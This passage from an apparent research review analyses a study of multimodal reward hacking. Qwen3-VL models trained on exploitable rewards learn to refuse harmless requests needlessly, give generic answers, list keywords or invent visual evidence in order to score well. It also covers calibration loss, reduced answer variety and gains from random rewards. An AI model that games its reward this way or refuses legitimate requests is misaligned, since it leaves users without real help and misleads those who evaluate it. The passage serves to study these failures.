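In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested rewards that were deliberately easy to exploit. Their main task gives Qwen3-VL an image and a request, and the model should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judges whether each response hacks the reward, for example by refusing needlessly or giving a generic answer.

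The hacking rate, the share of responses that the judge labelled as hacking, fell from 67.2% with 2 billion parameters to 45.5% with 8 billion. Both rates were measured after training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, under an extreme reward. The reward was +5 for one exact refusal sentence, +1 for any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for anything else, with deductions for length. It did not depend on the image or on whether the request was risky.

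The figure therefore measures how often training on a bad reward produced bad responses, not a loss of perception. Larger models did better, but only with DAPO. With GRPO the rate stayed between 48% and 53%, and with RLOO, a related algorithm that compares each answer with the average of the others, it was 67–68%.

The highest rates may be close to a ceiling. The judge doesn't count a proper refusal of a risky request as hacking, so if two thirds of the test requests were harmless, a model that refused everything would score about 67%.

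In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues used GRPO with more realistic rewards. These are the hacking rates on clearly harmless or clearly risky requests, in percent:

| Reward | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice between answering and refusing | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| With credit for words from a reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
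| With a keyword check of visual evidence as well | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Comparing responses with a reference answer helped at every size, but the keyword check made hacking slightly more common. With 320 test requests, chance could explain any one of these increases. However, hacking rose in all four cases, and when the researchers included ambiguous requests, the increase for the smallest model was 6.1 points, or about two standard errors.

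The scoring rule suggests why the check backfired. It compares a response with a list of words for things in the image and adds

0.5 × 1.5 × √(share of listed words that the response mentions)

It also subtracts 1.6 (0.8 × 2.0) times the share of the response's content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer. If the list has 16 words, a response that mentions four of them gains 0.375, whether or not it says anything true about those objects. If a quarter of its content words are accurate but missing from both, it loses 0.40. A bare list of objects can therefore score higher than a correct description in the model's own words.

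Yao and colleagues also tried a training reward in which a language model judged whether each response was grounded in the image. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%, but this was on chart questions, so the task changed along with the check. They used Qwen3-VL-235B both for this reward and to judge hacking, so some of the small improvement may reflect responses that suited this judge.

The conclusion that reinforcement learning creates new failures is based on evidence that hacking is often more common among responses that earn more reward than the earlier model's response to the same request. But the measure doesn't account for whether the earlier response was already hacking, so some of these failures may not be new.

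This kind of hacking differs from most of the grounding losses described earlier because the rewarded response is often wrong or useless. In the closest match, the trained model answers a question about a chart correctly but invents the visual evidence. A better check of the final answer would stop needless refusals but would not catch invented evidence.

### Lost skills, calibration and variety

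OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 text model trained on human preferences, did worse than its predecessor GPT-3 on some standard language tests, a loss its developers called an "alignment tax". As Phan and colleagues describe, OpenAI reduced this loss by mixing in updates on the original pretraining text. The decline looks like forgetting and closely resembles the loss of object marking that replay reversed. Some newer training recipes weaken or remove the KL penalty to encourage exploration, which Phan and colleagues think could make forgetting worse. Even so, as the earlier comparisons showed, reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

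Reward training can also harm calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. A right-or-wrong reward can cause this. Suppose the evidence makes one answer 60% likely and another 40% likely. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while a model that always gives the likelier one is right 60% of the time. Training therefore favours more certainty than the evidence supports.

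Yao and colleagues cite later work in which GRPO made models overconfident when predicting partly random outcomes. A reward for correct answers doesn't measure calibration or grounding, so either can get worse during training. But a model can become overconfident while still reading the image as well as before, which is another reason to be cautious in interpreting the shrinking entropy gap in video models.

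Reinforcement learning can also make a model's answers less varied. Phan and colleagues cite studies in which it raised a model's accuracy on a single attempt but lowered pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For example, a model with a 30% chance of success on every question has a pass@8 of 94%. If training makes it always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest, its single-attempt accuracy rises to 50%, but its pass@8 falls to 50%.

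Less variety in a model's attempts can contribute to a loss of grounding if the attempts that disappear are the ones in which the model looks at the image. It can also be harmless, since a model that always looks may give very uniform answers. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning only selects among existing abilities. On the constructed plots, Ye and colleagues found that training raised discovery accuracy from 0.143 to 0.629 even where the original model had failed to identify the right point. The gains therefore extended beyond the points the original model had identified, though it might have found some of the others with more attempts.

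### Gains from random rewards

Some Qwen models improve at mathematics when trained with random rewards, and researchers have proposed several explanations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traced such gains on the MATH-500 benchmark to memorised answers, and found no meaningful gain on newly generated ten-step calculations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern of memorisation in Qwen models but not in LLaMA or OLMo. Small gains on another benchmark, LiveMathBench, came from the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that the model changed how it laid out its solutions.

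Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, obtained gains on newly generated arithmetic problems with OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained two of its pretraining checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the responses, its accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the earlier one.

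This also counts against the simpler explanation that stronger models benefit more because they write fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, which Mao and colleagues attribute to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). Here both checkpoints trained on the same wrong answers.

The average gains can come from large improvements in only a few runs. When the earlier checkpoint had written the responses, the later one gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, but 4.2 of those points came from a single run that rose from 13.5% to 80.0%.

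The training prompts also matter. Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems started at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards can help a model when the training prompts cover only mathematics, but make it worse when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects.

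A mathematics instruction without a problem resembles a geometry question without its diagram, except that blind training also rewards correct answers. Gains from random rewards therefore fit the earlier suggestion that blind training partly strengthens habits the model already has, but they don't explain why a model would lose the ability to read images.
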